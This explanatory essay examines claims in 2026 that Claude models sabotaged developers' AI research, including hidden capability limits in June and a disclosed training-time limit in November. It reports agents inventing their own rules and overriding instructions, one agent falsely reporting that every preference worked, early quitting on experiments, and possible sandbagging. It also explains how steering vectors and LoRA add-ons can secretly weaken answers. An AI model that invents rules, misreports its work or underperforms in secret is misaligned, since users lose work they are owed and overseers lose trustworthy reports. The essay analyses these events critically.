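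According to the guide, Fable 5.2 also sometimes stops before finishing a long job, perhaps because of an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at the low and medium "effort" settings, which control how much the model thinks. A user who saw only the disappointing result might think Claude was holding back. But the agent often ends with a list of the remaining work, so the user has a chance to notice that it stopped early.

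### What Anthropic offers as support

Arbus argued that overcaution has nothing to do with holding back AI research. According to 虎嗅网, he said that it also occurs in models that lack Fable 5.2's training-time limit, such as Opus 5.5, and that Anthropic's own staff run into it in their work.

The first reason is good but incomplete. If two models behave the same way and only one has the limit, the limit is probably not the cause. Keeper's trouble began before Fable 5.2 came out, which also supports this. But the limit could still make an existing habit worse. Only a comparison of how often it happens in each model would show that, and Arbus gave no figures. Anthropic's guide lists the build-up of caution among the things to watch for in a model that "behaves differently from earlier models in a few ways". This suggests that something changed in Fable 5.2, though the guide does not say whether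 the change was for the worse.

The second reason, if true, makes it unlikely that Anthropic trained Claude to sabotage competitors. Anthropic would hardly train Claude to spoil its own research, yet its engineers would be running into the same rules that Claude made up. But the public has only Arbus's word for this, and he published no examples.

Anthropic should be able to provide figures on Claude's overcaution. 新智元, citing a leaked letter from a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reports that Anthropic itself uses more than a third of the computing power that runs Claude, at a cost of $420 million a month. The article calls this hypocritical, since Anthropic limits Claude's research skills for customers while using Claude heavily in its own research. But if the figures are right, overcaution also costs Anthropic a lot of money, and the company can measure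 it across an enormous number of its own sessions. Developers would learn more from even a simple count of how often Claude's own rules override an instruction, in AI research and in other work, than from Arbus's assurance.

Neither reason helps Anthropic against Kozloski. If the same habit is common in several models, more customers are exposed to it.

虎嗅网's article argues that Arbus missed the point altogether, and that developers did not want a technical explanation, because they had stopped believing that Anthropic cared what they thought. That is too dismissive, since the explanation gives developers something specific to look for in their logs. But Arbus was asking for trust when Anthropic had little of it, and publishing a few logs would have helped.

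### The advice to users and what followed

Arbus suggested that users ask Claude to review the rules it has made for itself and remove them. KIberblick restates this more practically as having Claude list its rules, then striking out the unnecessary ones. This takes almost no effort and would probably have helped the game studio, where a list of 58 policies would have alarmed anyone who saw it.

The method's weakness is that it relies on Claude to recognise the rules it wrote itself. After a rule has passed through several sets of notes, Claude may list it as the customer's. If the Keeper engineer whom Claude wrongly reassured about skin tone had asked for such a list, the restriction might not have been on it. Reading the notes and the history of code changes is slower but safer, because they show when a rule first appeared and who wrote it.

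Deleting a rule can also be awkward. For programs that connect directly to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's guide recommends changing the agent's instructions and notes only in new conversations, because editing the earlier text of a saved conversation can cause an error. During a conversation, the developer has to put the correction in the newest message. The old rule stays in the conversation, and the agent may still follow it.

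KIberblick itself advises against letting the agent that built a training run be the only judge of the results. A separate measurement of speed, or a set of sample pictures chosen in advance, can reveal a bad run whether the agent was overcautious, mistaken or malicious.

Arbus asked people with suspicious cases to send Anthropic their session ID, which Claude Code displays when the user types "/status". KIberblick says that only such reports can establish whether a case was overcaution, the training-time limit or a real error. They would help, because Anthropic can compare a session with what it knows about its own training and safeguards, but the accuser would depend on the accused company to report what it found. Kozloski's offer to show his original logs to independent researchers avoids that problem, at least for the question of what Claude did.

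Arbus said that Anthropic was working to reduce overcaution in future models. He gave no date and promised no change to the models already on sale. On 29 November, Elon Musk, who owns a competing company, wrote on X that Anthropic was investigating the matter and that he hoped to see progress. Coverage that day reported no findings.

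## The error Anthropic admitted: hidden limits in June 2026

Anthropic concedes one thing to its accusers. In June, for two days after releasing Claude Fable 5, it weakened the model's answers to some requests about building advanced AI without telling the people who asked.

Anthropic's launch post of 9 June listed the subjects on which a filter would pass a request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The company promised that users would "be informed whenever this occurs". The post did not mention AI development. Anthropic disclosed its limits on that subject only in the system card, on page 13 of 319, where few people would look.

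### The passage on page 13

Anthropic soon rewrote the passage, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had already copied most of it into *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. The company wrote that it had "implemented new interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Claude is a large language model (LLM), and "frontier" refers to the most advanced ones.

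Anthropic gave three examples of such work: pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, and the design of the chips used for training. A pretraining pipeline collects and cleans the enormous amount of text a language model first learns from, and feeds it to the model. Distributed training infrastructure is the software that spreads the training over thousands of chips and keeps it going when some fail.

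Only large organisations do much of this work, so an artist training a small image model was not the stated target. But a laboratory training a large protein model also has to spread the job over many chips, and its code may look much like a rival's. A filter that checks only the request can easily confuse the two.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the part of the card that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Many people on X insisted that the true rate must be much higher. Outsiders could not check, because Anthropic did not notify the people affected.

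### How to weaken a model's answers

The card listed prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning after the words "methods such as", so it doesn't establish which of them Anthropic used. All three are interventions applied when the model handles a request. A separate AI system, called a classifier, reads each request and flags those that seem to concern frontier development, and the intervention applies only to the flagged requests.

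Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 for code to spread a training run over 4,000 chips, and the classifier flags the request.

With prompt modification, Anthropic's servers change the engineer's prompt before it reaches the model. They might add an instruction to keep the answer general or to suggest only standard techniques. The model answers the changed prompt, while the engineer still sees the original on the screen.

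A steering vector changes the model's internal activity without changing the text. At each stage of processing, a language model represents what it has read as a long list of numbers. Researchers can record these lists while the model handles expert code and again while it handles beginners' code, then subtract the expert average from the beginner average. The difference is a direction that corresponds roughly to "more like a beginner". If the list at some stage is *h* and the direction is *v*, the servers replace *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change. The model then continues from the altered numbers, and its answer becomes more like a beginner's.

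Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adds a small trained component to the model. In the most common version, called LoRA, engineers leave a layer's original table of numbers unchanged and add the product of two much thinner tables to it. A layer with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million numbers. Two tables 10,000 long and 8 wide hold 160,000, so they are quick to train and easy to switch on for a single request. Companies normally use such add-ons to teach a model something, but one trained on mediocre answers about distributed training would make the model's answers on that subject mediocre too.

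These methods are hard to aim precisely. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the limits caused "repeated reasoning failures" and signs of apparent distress in the model. Anthropic monitors such signs in case its models have experiences that matter morally. The launched version did not increase the signs of distress, but that result does not show how often it reasoned badly.

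Users who asked a flagged cybersecurity or biology question received Opus 4.8's best effort and a notice naming the model. They could then rephrase the question, report a false alarm or take the work elsewhere. The engineer with 4,000 chips instead received a weakened answer under Fable's name. On a plan that charged by use, that answer was also billed at Fable's price, which was twice that of Opus 4.8.

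### Why Anthropic limited this work

Anthropic said in the card that it set the limits because it was worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", although it was unsure how severe that risk was. Recent Claude models had become useful in developing their successors, so a rival with access to Fable could use it to speed up its own development.

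Anthropic had described its wider concern on 4 June in an essay called *When AI builds itself*. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the essay described AI doing a growing share of Anthropic's research and argued the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Anthropic indicated it would not pause alone, because less careful developers could then catch up.

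Anthropic's other reason was to enforce its terms of service, which already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Such a rule mostly restrains people who care about following rules, but the company argued that limiting the model itself would also stop "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Thezvi reports that Anthropic later clarified that it mainly meant foreign adversaries. A lab in another country can ignore an American company's terms and open a new account whenever it loses one.

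Anthropic explained why the limit was secret only when it apologised, in a post from its ClaudeDevs account on X. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard. If a notice appears whenever the filter catches a request, a rival can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. To withstand that, the filter has to catch the rewordings too, and therefore catches many innocent questions that resemble them. Building such a filter also takes time. With a hidden limit, the rival can't easily tell which wording worked, so the filter can be narrow and the company can release the model sooner.

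The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it does not account for hidden mistakes. When a visible filter stops a harmless biology question, the user can complain and Anthropic can correct the filter. An engineer who wrongly receives a weakened answer sees no error to report. Once the model was in use, customers therefore could not verify the narrowness that Anthropic valued, and Anthropic largely could not either.

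The secrecy was also less useful against a capable rival than it seems. Anthropic had published the policy, so a laboratory could test for the hidden limits by giving Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same engineering tasks and comparing the results. A large laboratory could do this more easily than a graduate student could.

### The objections

Lambert, who builds openly available models, objected mainly to the secrecy, writing in Interconnects on the day of the release. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI", because it no longer does what the user can reasonably assume it is doing. He also found it inconsistent that Anthropic used visible filters for cyberattacks and dangerous biology but not for AI research, which suggested to him that the company was protecting its market position. And he argued that researchers outside the big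 laboratories make AI safer by studying it independently, so weakening their tools would do harm even if few of them were affected.

His question about visible filters was a strong one. If secrecy gave better protection with fewer false alarms, Anthropic had at least as much reason to use it against people looking for help with a biological weapon. Anthropic said it had wanted to release Fable quickly, which suggests that it had simply not finished a visible filter for AI research. That is less sinister than Lambert's theory, but it is not a good reason to mislead customers.

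Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, objected on behalf of AI safety as well as users. He called the hidden weakening "shockingly hostile" and wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). He was predicting how people would react, and in November critics did make that argument about the limits on Fable 5.2.

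Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, attacked the safety reasoning. He argued that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while holding others back, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. His objection is hard to answer if the aim was to slow AI development as a whole. It is weaker against Anthropic's narrower aim of keeping the most powerful systems away from careless developers. But that aim depends on Anthropic being careful itself, and Anthropic was the one judging whether it was.

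Behnam Neyshabur helped lead Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist before he left the company. He mocked the policy by imagining Claude's reply to someone working on Alzheimer's disease: "I'm becoming a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part of it." Anthropic had not said that it would limit medical research, and its stated target was much narrower. But medical researchers also train large models, and under a hidden policy they couldn't tell whether the filter had mistaken their work for a rival's. More broadly, Neyshabur believed that concentrating such abilities in one company slows science down.

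In The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an open-source AI start-up, described the message he took from the policy as "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research."

### The defence

Hardly anybody outside Anthropic defended the secrecy. Those who took the company's side mostly defended its right to restrict the work or thought the anger was excessive.

The most developed defence came from thezvi, who thought it reasonable for a company to stop customers from using its product to build a competitor, whether for safety, profit or both. He pointed out that customers had lost nothing, since Opus 4.8 was still on sale under the same conditions. He also thought the hidden limit was the least disruptive option if judged only by the answers people received, because it would affect so few requests. He added that every AI company trains its models to avoid some subjects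 in ways users can't see.

Yet he called the decision "a no good, very bad move", because far more people fear a hidden limit than are affected by it. If the filter affects 0.03% of requests but a tenth of all organisations begin to wonder whether it has affected theirs, it does more damage than a visible filter that stops ten times as many requests. This argument seems right, and it holds even if Anthropic meant well.

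Some well-known people praised the model without addressing the hidden limits. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote about how well it performed. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### The reversal and when it happened

Published accounts date the reversal to either 10 or 11 June, partly because Anthropic announced it late in the day. Fable 5 came out on Tuesday 9 June. Fortune published its story on the backlash at 1:43 p.m. New York time on Wednesday 10 June. The early version, Goldman's *Anthropic accused of 'secret sabotage' as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities*, doesn't mention a reversal and says Anthropic had not responded. The magazine later added the company's apology but kept the original time on the page, which makes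 the reversal look earlier than it was.

The announcement came "late on Wednesday evening", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, when it was already Thursday the 11th in Europe. Anthropic apologised in a statement to WIRED and said that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the statement on the 11th. Anthropic issued the revised system card the same day, with a note that the safeguards' behaviour had changed.

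So Anthropic made the announcement on 10 June, US time, and "two days" means the 9th and 10th. When the last hidden limit stopped working is less certain. The ClaudeDevs post promised visible fallbacks "starting this week", and a few days later for one feature for programmers. The revised card describes the change as complete, which suggests any delay was short.

The visible version had been in use only briefly when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for every customer on 12 June. It did so because the US government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using the model. The order concerned a way to bypass the cybersecurity safeguards and was unrelated to the limits on AI research. Fable 5 later returned to sale.

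Anthropic had kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. Requests about frontier development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice. Such requests from programs connected directly to Claude would be blocked, with a reason given. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* explained this change clearly but got the original policy wrong. It reported that researchers had noticed Fable sending their requests to a lesser model, and that the documentation did not mention it. The card did mention the limit, and specified that Fable would not hand the request to another model. The outcry began when people read the card, and the critics quoted in the press objected to the policy rather than to a bad answer they had received.

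When Anthropic announced the change, it said that a visible filter has to be broader, so more harmless requests would trigger it until the company had improved it. Fable's other filters had already caught harmless requests. On the Wednesday, Understanding AI's reporter asked the model "What is protein?" and the biology filter passed the question to Opus 4.8. A day later, Fable answered it normally. Most researchers seem to have preferred this kind of nuisance to hidden limits. People can also notice a visible filter's mistakes, which helps them get corrected quickly, as this one was.

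Lambert gave Anthropic credit for the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust. Ball also thought the company had quickly done the right thing, according to thezvi. Willison welcomed the new visibility and wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether, as did the newsletter The Batch. Its piece *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* compared the policy to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write programs that compete with Microsoft's own.

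### What Anthropic admitted

Anthropic admitted that for two days it had limited Fable 5's effectiveness on some requests about frontier AI development, that it had deliberately hidden this from the affected users, and that hiding it was wrong. It did not apologise for wanting to limit the work. Much of the talk about the admission in November suggested it was broader than this.

Anthropic also did not admit to inserting faults into anybody's code. It wrote in the card that it aimed to make Claude less effective, and that the model would "still respond helpfully". If the engineer with 4,000 chips receives an ordinary design where Fable could have produced an excellent one, the training run takes longer. A planted fault could make the run fail after a week, or produce a damaged model that looks sound.

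The difference between sandbagging and sabotage could have been smaller in practice. Weaker models make more mistakes, so a method that weakens a model can produce faulty code even if nobody chose the fault. Giving an engineer a sound but ordinary design would have been sandbagging, ordered by Anthropic. If the engineer built on errors caused by the weakening, "sabotage" would be a fair word for it. Without examples of the weakened answers, it is impossible to tell which happened more often, or whether the effect was large enough for anybody to notice.

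The list of methods also complicates Arbus's denial that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. If Anthropic used parameter-efficient fine-tuning in June, it had trained an add-on to make some of Claude's answers worse. His statement could still be true of the Claude models themselves, and of everything since June. But it would have been easier to believe if the company had fully explained which methods it used.

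### What June adds to the November accusations

In June, thezvi warned that users would now suspect sabotage "every time any output around ML [machine learning] looks weird". Five months later, developers who got strange results suspected sabotage.

Lambert had also described a possible next step, in which a model silently manipulates a workplace because it considers the work unsafe. He stressed that Anthropic had not taken this step, but the behavior is close to what Jake Kozloski later said Claude had done at Keeper. Someone who had read Lambert's essay could therefore see Kozloski's logs as the next stage of a known plan.

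Users had complained about other unannounced changes too. Goldman notes that Anthropic quietly altered Claude Code earlier in the year, and developers said the tool got worse. When a popular X account called BeffJezos helped the old system card passage circulate again in November, it reached many people who already doubted the company's openness.

These are good reasons to ask Anthropic hard questions, but they are not evidence that it damaged the work of Schirano, Astropulse or Kozloski. The June limits applied to Fable 5 and to requests that a filter classified as frontier language-model development. Keeper's rules appeared in October, in code for a dating service. Astropulse was training an image model on his own pixel art, which an inaccurate filter might have flagged in June, but Anthropic says the hidden limit had ended long before November.

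The type of harm also differs. Weakening Claude's answers could explain slow or unimaginative code, but not why an agent invented a rule about skin tone and then reported that every preference was working. Pearl distinguishes the two cases by intent, since Anthropic designed the June behaviour and denies designing the November behaviour. Anthropic's intent in November is the point in dispute, so it can't settle the matter, but the effects on users' work differed whatever Anthropic intended.

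Anthropic's defenders could argue that the company disclosed the June limits itself and would presumably do so again. This argument is weaker than it looks, because disclosure brought Anthropic two days of abuse, and a cynical company might have concluded that it should keep quiet next time. But that is only a guess about motives, and it would fit any outcome, since even Anthropic's silence could be taken as a sign that it was hiding a limit.

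Some extra suspicion is reasonable after June. But it applies equally to all disappointing AI research code Claude writes, including code that is bad for ordinary reasons. To show that a particular project was a target, a developer would need evidence from that project.

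## The limits Anthropic announced, and whether they count as sabotage

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it again restricted how much the models could help with AI research. This time it built the main restriction into the models during training and announced it at launch. Anthropic had therefore told developers in general terms what it was doing before some of them complained later that month, and the two sides disagreed about whether that disclosure was enough.

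### The skills Anthropic held back

Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had limited progress in "the specific research capabilities that could most directly accelerate AI development". Drew Breunig later cited this sentence against the company, according to Barlark's *Anthropic Insists Claude Is Not Sabotaging Work, Merely Enforcing Its Own Rules* (2026), a satirical article written by a Claude model. KIberblick lists two of these capabilities, optimising kernels for AI chips and improving the architecture of large language models. The new models perform at about the level of Opus 5.5 in both.

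Faster kernels let a laboratory do more training on the same chips. Suppose one operation takes 40% of the time in a training run, and an engineer finds a kernel that does it twice as fast. The run now takes 80% as long, so the laboratory can do a quarter more training in a year. A better architecture can have a similar effect by reaching the same quality with fewer calculations. Both gains carry over to the next model, which may help engineers find more of them.

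Anthropic also said the limit does not affect classical AI and machine-learning research, agentic coding, or interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. On paper, these exemptions cover most of what the November accusers were doing. Neither Kozloski's attraction model nor Astropulse's image generator is a language model.

The boundary is less clear in practice because many image generators use the same kind of layers as language models, so someone designing one may need the knowledge that Anthropic held back. KIberblick says more generally that Anthropic cannot rule out effects on work that users regard as ordinary machine learning.

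Still, Opus 5.5 is highly capable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, judges in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better for most purposes. He still uses Opus 5.5 for most things and keeps Fable for difficult, complex or long jobs. A model as capable as Opus 5.5 should be able to cache embeddings or leave a component unfrozen when told to. If the limit works as Anthropic describes, it could explain a kernel that is merely good, but not the simple faults in Astropulse's code.

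### Why Anthropic wanted a limit

The choice of skills reflects Anthropic's already public worry that AI was beginning to speed up its own development. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named this as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down.

By then, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how far this had gone at Anthropic. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

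Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this. METR used an Anthropic index that combines benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

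The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent more complex work. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) gave a simpler account, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

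Even a 1.4-fold speed-up would help a competitor a lot. If Anthropic sold a model with every research skill it could train, any laboratory with an account, including those with weaker safeguards, could buy some of the same speed-up. METR's report did not prompt the limit. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's observation that the release was the company's first since the report, but it came only four days later, and Anthropic had to apply the limit during training.

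Some critics think Anthropic has understated the acceleration. In its public risk report in August, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in a private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

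A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a section of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here", Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the company's threshold for this type of risk either.

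If these critics are right, Anthropic had more reason to limit the skills. But the August wording reflects poorly on the company's disclosures. It was accurate but gave readers a less worrying impression than Anthropic's private figures would have.

### Fallbacks, refusals and the contract

Anthropic adds further restrictions when Fable 5.2 is in use, and these are visible. The older Opus 5 answers instead on a small group of topics. KIberblick gives the example of writing kernels for certain non-standard AI chips. Anthropic is stricter about these chips than about ordinary ones. One guess is that unusual chips have few ready-made kernels, so a model that writes them well removes one of the main obstacles to using the chips for training.

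新智元 describes this fallback as happening "in the background", which makes it sound like a repeat of June. KIberblick describes it as visible, and Arbus said users get a notice. One documented switch to Opus 5 without a notice would contradict Arbus's claim.

Other requests get no answer. When a program connected directly to Claude sends one, the reply contains the stop reason "refusal" and a category. For work that could help to develop competing AI models, the category is "frontier_llm", one of five listed in Anthropic's developer documentation. Anthropic warns there that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it. The warning does not establish how often this happens, so it does not support 新智元's conclusion that the filter cannot distinguish a laboratory building a large language model from ordinary university research. Even if such mistakes are rare, a university researcher whose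 work is blocked has to rephrase the request or use another model.

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to build competing models with Claude, whether or not a filter detects it. The company's rules on competition were already in the news that week, because KIberblick had just reported that one of Anthropic's customers was accused of distillation.

| Restriction | What it covers | What the user gets | How the user finds out |
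|---|---|---|---|
| Training-time limit | Kernel optimisation, language-model architecture and related skills | Fable 5.2's own answer, at about the level of Opus 5.5 | From the launch announcement |
| Fallback | A few topics, such as kernels for some non-standard chips | An answer from Opus 5 | From a notice |
| Refusal | Requests that could help to develop competing models | No answer | From a refusal message or the code "frontier_llm" |
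| Terms of service | Building competing models with Claude | No right to use Claude for this work | From the contract |

A customer who complains that Claude is bad at building a rival language model may therefore be asking for help that the contract rules out. That gives Anthropic a reason to refuse the job or close the account, but not a good reason to charge for the job and secretly do it badly.

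### What the system card reports about research

The new models' system card contains a result that could look like sabotage to a user. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A developer who asks whether one training method beats another, and gets a page of text from a model that ran no experiment, could easily think the model was refusing to try.

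The 63% figure needs caution because Kowalski's summary leaves out which test this was, how many attempts it covered and how Anthropic explains the result. The number of attempts matters because five out of eight rounds to 63%, as does 630 out of 1,000. With eight attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths. With a thousand, it would be within about three points of 63%.

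The result also needs to be compared with how Opus 5.5 does on the same test. If Opus 5.5 quits about as often, the training-time limit is probably not responsible, because Opus 5.5 does not have it. If Opus 5.5 nearly always runs the experiment, the limit becomes a plausible cause, and Anthropic would have to explain why a model capped at Opus 5.5's level did worse than Opus 5.5. It also matters whether the tests always required an experiment or the model could sometimes have answered from what it had read.

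Kowalski treats early quitting as a separate problem from the announced limit. Anthropic partly supports him by warning in its developer guide that Fable 5.2 sometimes stops before finishing a long job. The 63% figure concerns work that Claude did not do, so it does not match the main accusations. Astropulse and Keeper both complained about work that Claude had done. Astropulse's model trained for 24,000 steps, and Keeper's agents changed code that was in live use.

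Another part of the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, describes research outside AI. Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work on difficult scientific problems with Mythos 5.2. One group worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5.

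So in these subjects Mythos 5.2 was clearly better than the model whose level Anthropic had set as the limit for AI research. But its work had serious weaknesses. Anthropic reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that were only loosely relevant and mistaking small variations on existing work for new ideas. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The failures in this exercise occurred in biology, where Anthropic had no competitor to hold back, so they are evidence that Claude can do poor research for ordinary reasons. Machine-learning researchers who met the same failures in November might well have called them sabotage. However, these failures do not explain cases where an agent ignores a direct instruction.

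### Whether the limit fits the word

Arbus defended the limit by saying that it "impacts capability, but doesn't silently sabotage work." The argument is that Anthropic sold a less capable product than it could have made, and told its customers so. Similarly, a carmaker does not sabotage its customers by limiting its cars to 250 kilometres per hour if it prints the limit in the brochure.

This is a good argument if the limit works the way Anthropic describes. Sabotage in the strict sense involves pretence, and a model that never learned to write excellent kernels is not pretending when it writes the best one it can. Much depends on how Anthropic applied the limit, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, publicly asked the company to explain this. If the model learned the skill and then learned to hide it, its merely good kernels would be hard to distinguish from sandbagging.

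Tim Sweeney disagrees with Arbus and argues that quietly weakening a model on the tasks of developers who compete with its maker is sabotage. His description fits the June limits well but the November limit less well, because that limit applies to everybody.

But Sweeney has a point about who the limits affect most. Anthropic chose which skills to limit based on what AI developers can do with them, and many AI developers compete with Anthropic. Limits that apply to everyone can still affect mainly these developers, who would have reason to suspect that Anthropic had them in mind.

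The strongest point against the charge is that competitors can easily avoid the limit. Pietro Schirano now sends his research to models from OpenAI and Google, and anyone else can do the same. The restriction therefore costs Anthropic sales and does little to hold back its rivals, which makes it a strange choice for a company whose only aim is to defeat its competitors. For the same reason, it probably does little to slow AI development.

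Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has long argued for strict controls on advanced models, objected to the secrecy. According to 新智元, he considers it unforgivable to spoil a user's work without telling them, both in professional engineering and in training AI to share human aims. His view matters because he can't be accused of wanting faster AI development. He would still allow a company to refuse the work openly. His objection would not apply to fallbacks with a notice or refusals with a code, nor to the training-time limit if the launch announcement counts as telling the user.

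### Whether a notice at launch is enough

The announcement helps people choose a model. Based on it, KIberblick advises developers who need fast kernels or new language-model architectures not to pay extra for Fable 5.2, because Opus 5.5 is about as good at those jobs. A customer who reads that before buying has no reason to feel cheated.

The announcement is much less help to someone trying to understand a bad result. The driver of a car limited to 250 km/h can see on the speedometer when it has reached that speed, but Claude has no equivalent. An engineer at a hospital who trains a model to read scans might ask Fable 5.2 to speed up one of its layers and get slow code back. Anthropic may have held back the skill she needed, the layer may be hard to speed up, or Claude may have made a mistake. She could spend days looking for a mistake when the cause was Anthropic's limit.

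She can't judge by comparing models either. If Fable 5.2 does no better than Opus 5.5 on her job, the limit might be the cause. But Mowshowitz found that the new model gains little over Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and loses to it on a few, so a disappointing result from the more expensive model is normal even without a limit. Only results clearly below Opus 5.5's, repeated over many attempts, would suggest that Anthropic had done more than it announced.

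The announcement was public, but many users will not have seen it. Some work for companies where a manager picked the model months ago, and others use a product that another company built on Claude.

Anthropic could fix part of this. Adding a notice to every affected answer would be difficult, because a limit trained into the model doesn't switch on at a particular moment. But the company's filters already detect some kinds of kernel work and pass it to Opus 5. Anthropic could use a similar filter to tell users, in Fable's other answers about kernels, that it has limited this skill. The notice would sometimes appear by mistake, but that would be much less of a nuisance than a mistaken refusal.

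The launch notice is enough to clear Anthropic of sabotage in the strict sense, because the company did not pretend that the model had the skill. But Anthropic was only partly open, since a developer who gets unexplained bad code still has to guess whether the limit was involved, and after June many will guess that it was.

### Whether Anthropic exempts itself

新智元's sharpest complaint is that Anthropic uses Claude for the same work it restricts. The article adapts a Chinese proverb, in which officials may start fires but ordinary people may not light lamps, to say that officials may run AI that improves itself but the people may not adjust a learning rate. The claim about learning rates is unfair, since nothing in the announcement stops anyone from adjusting one. The claim about self-improving AI is closer to the truth. According to the article, Anthropic's researchers run hundreds or thousands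 of Claude agents to improve the architecture of its next models and rewrite low-level code for its chips, which are almost exactly the two skills it limited for everyone else.

Some of the figures look doubtful. The article reports that each researcher uses more than 25 billion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies measure a model's use. At Fable 5.2's public price of $8 per million input tokens, 25 billion would cost $200,000 a day, or about $6 million a month. The $420 million that Anthropic reportedly spends on its own use each month would then cover only about 70 people. Anthropic doesn't pay its own public prices, but the 25 billion figure more likely describes its heaviest users than its average ones.

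METR's assessment is better evidence. If AI accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, the company benefits greatly from the kind of help it is reluctant to sell. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The same reasoning supports the limit on Fable 5.2, and both the limit and the redactions preserve Anthropic's advantage.

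Anthropic also has unreleased models, and METR saw performance data for some of them. KIberblick and 新智元, which describe the limit in the most detail, do not mention whether Anthropic's researchers use a version without it. If they have the same limit, Anthropic is giving up some speed for the sake of caution; otherwise, it is restricting only other people.

An exemption would not make the limit sabotage, because a company can be hypocritical without deceiving its customers about what they are buying. But it would weaken the case that the limit makes the world safer. Jeremy Howard made this objection in June, and METR's figures strengthen it, because they suggest that frontier AI is advancing quickly inside Anthropic while the company asks others to slow down. Anthropic would probably reply that it is more careful than its competitors, but this will only persuade outsiders who trust its opinion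 of itself.

### The loss of trust

According to Barlark, Breunig believes Anthropic has forfeited the confidence of many people "working at the bleeding edge of AI". His opinion is useful because it doesn't depend on Claude being guilty of sabotage. He is sceptical of those stories, and had pointed out that a model's apology proves nothing and warned that users can mistake an agent's initiative for sabotage.

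The limit contributes to that problem even if it never affected the accusers' code. Before Anthropic announced it, a researcher who got poor work from Claude could assume that the company wanted the model to do well. Anthropic has now said that it does not want the model to do as well as it could in some subjects. The researcher has to decide whether her work falls within those subjects, using a description that gives only a few examples.

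新智元 reports that more developers now refuse to leave a single agent running overnight, and that they use Gemini 4 Neon or small watchdog programs to review Claude's code line by line. The article gives no numbers, so this may be a habit of a few vocal people. Still, having a second model read every line takes them time and money.

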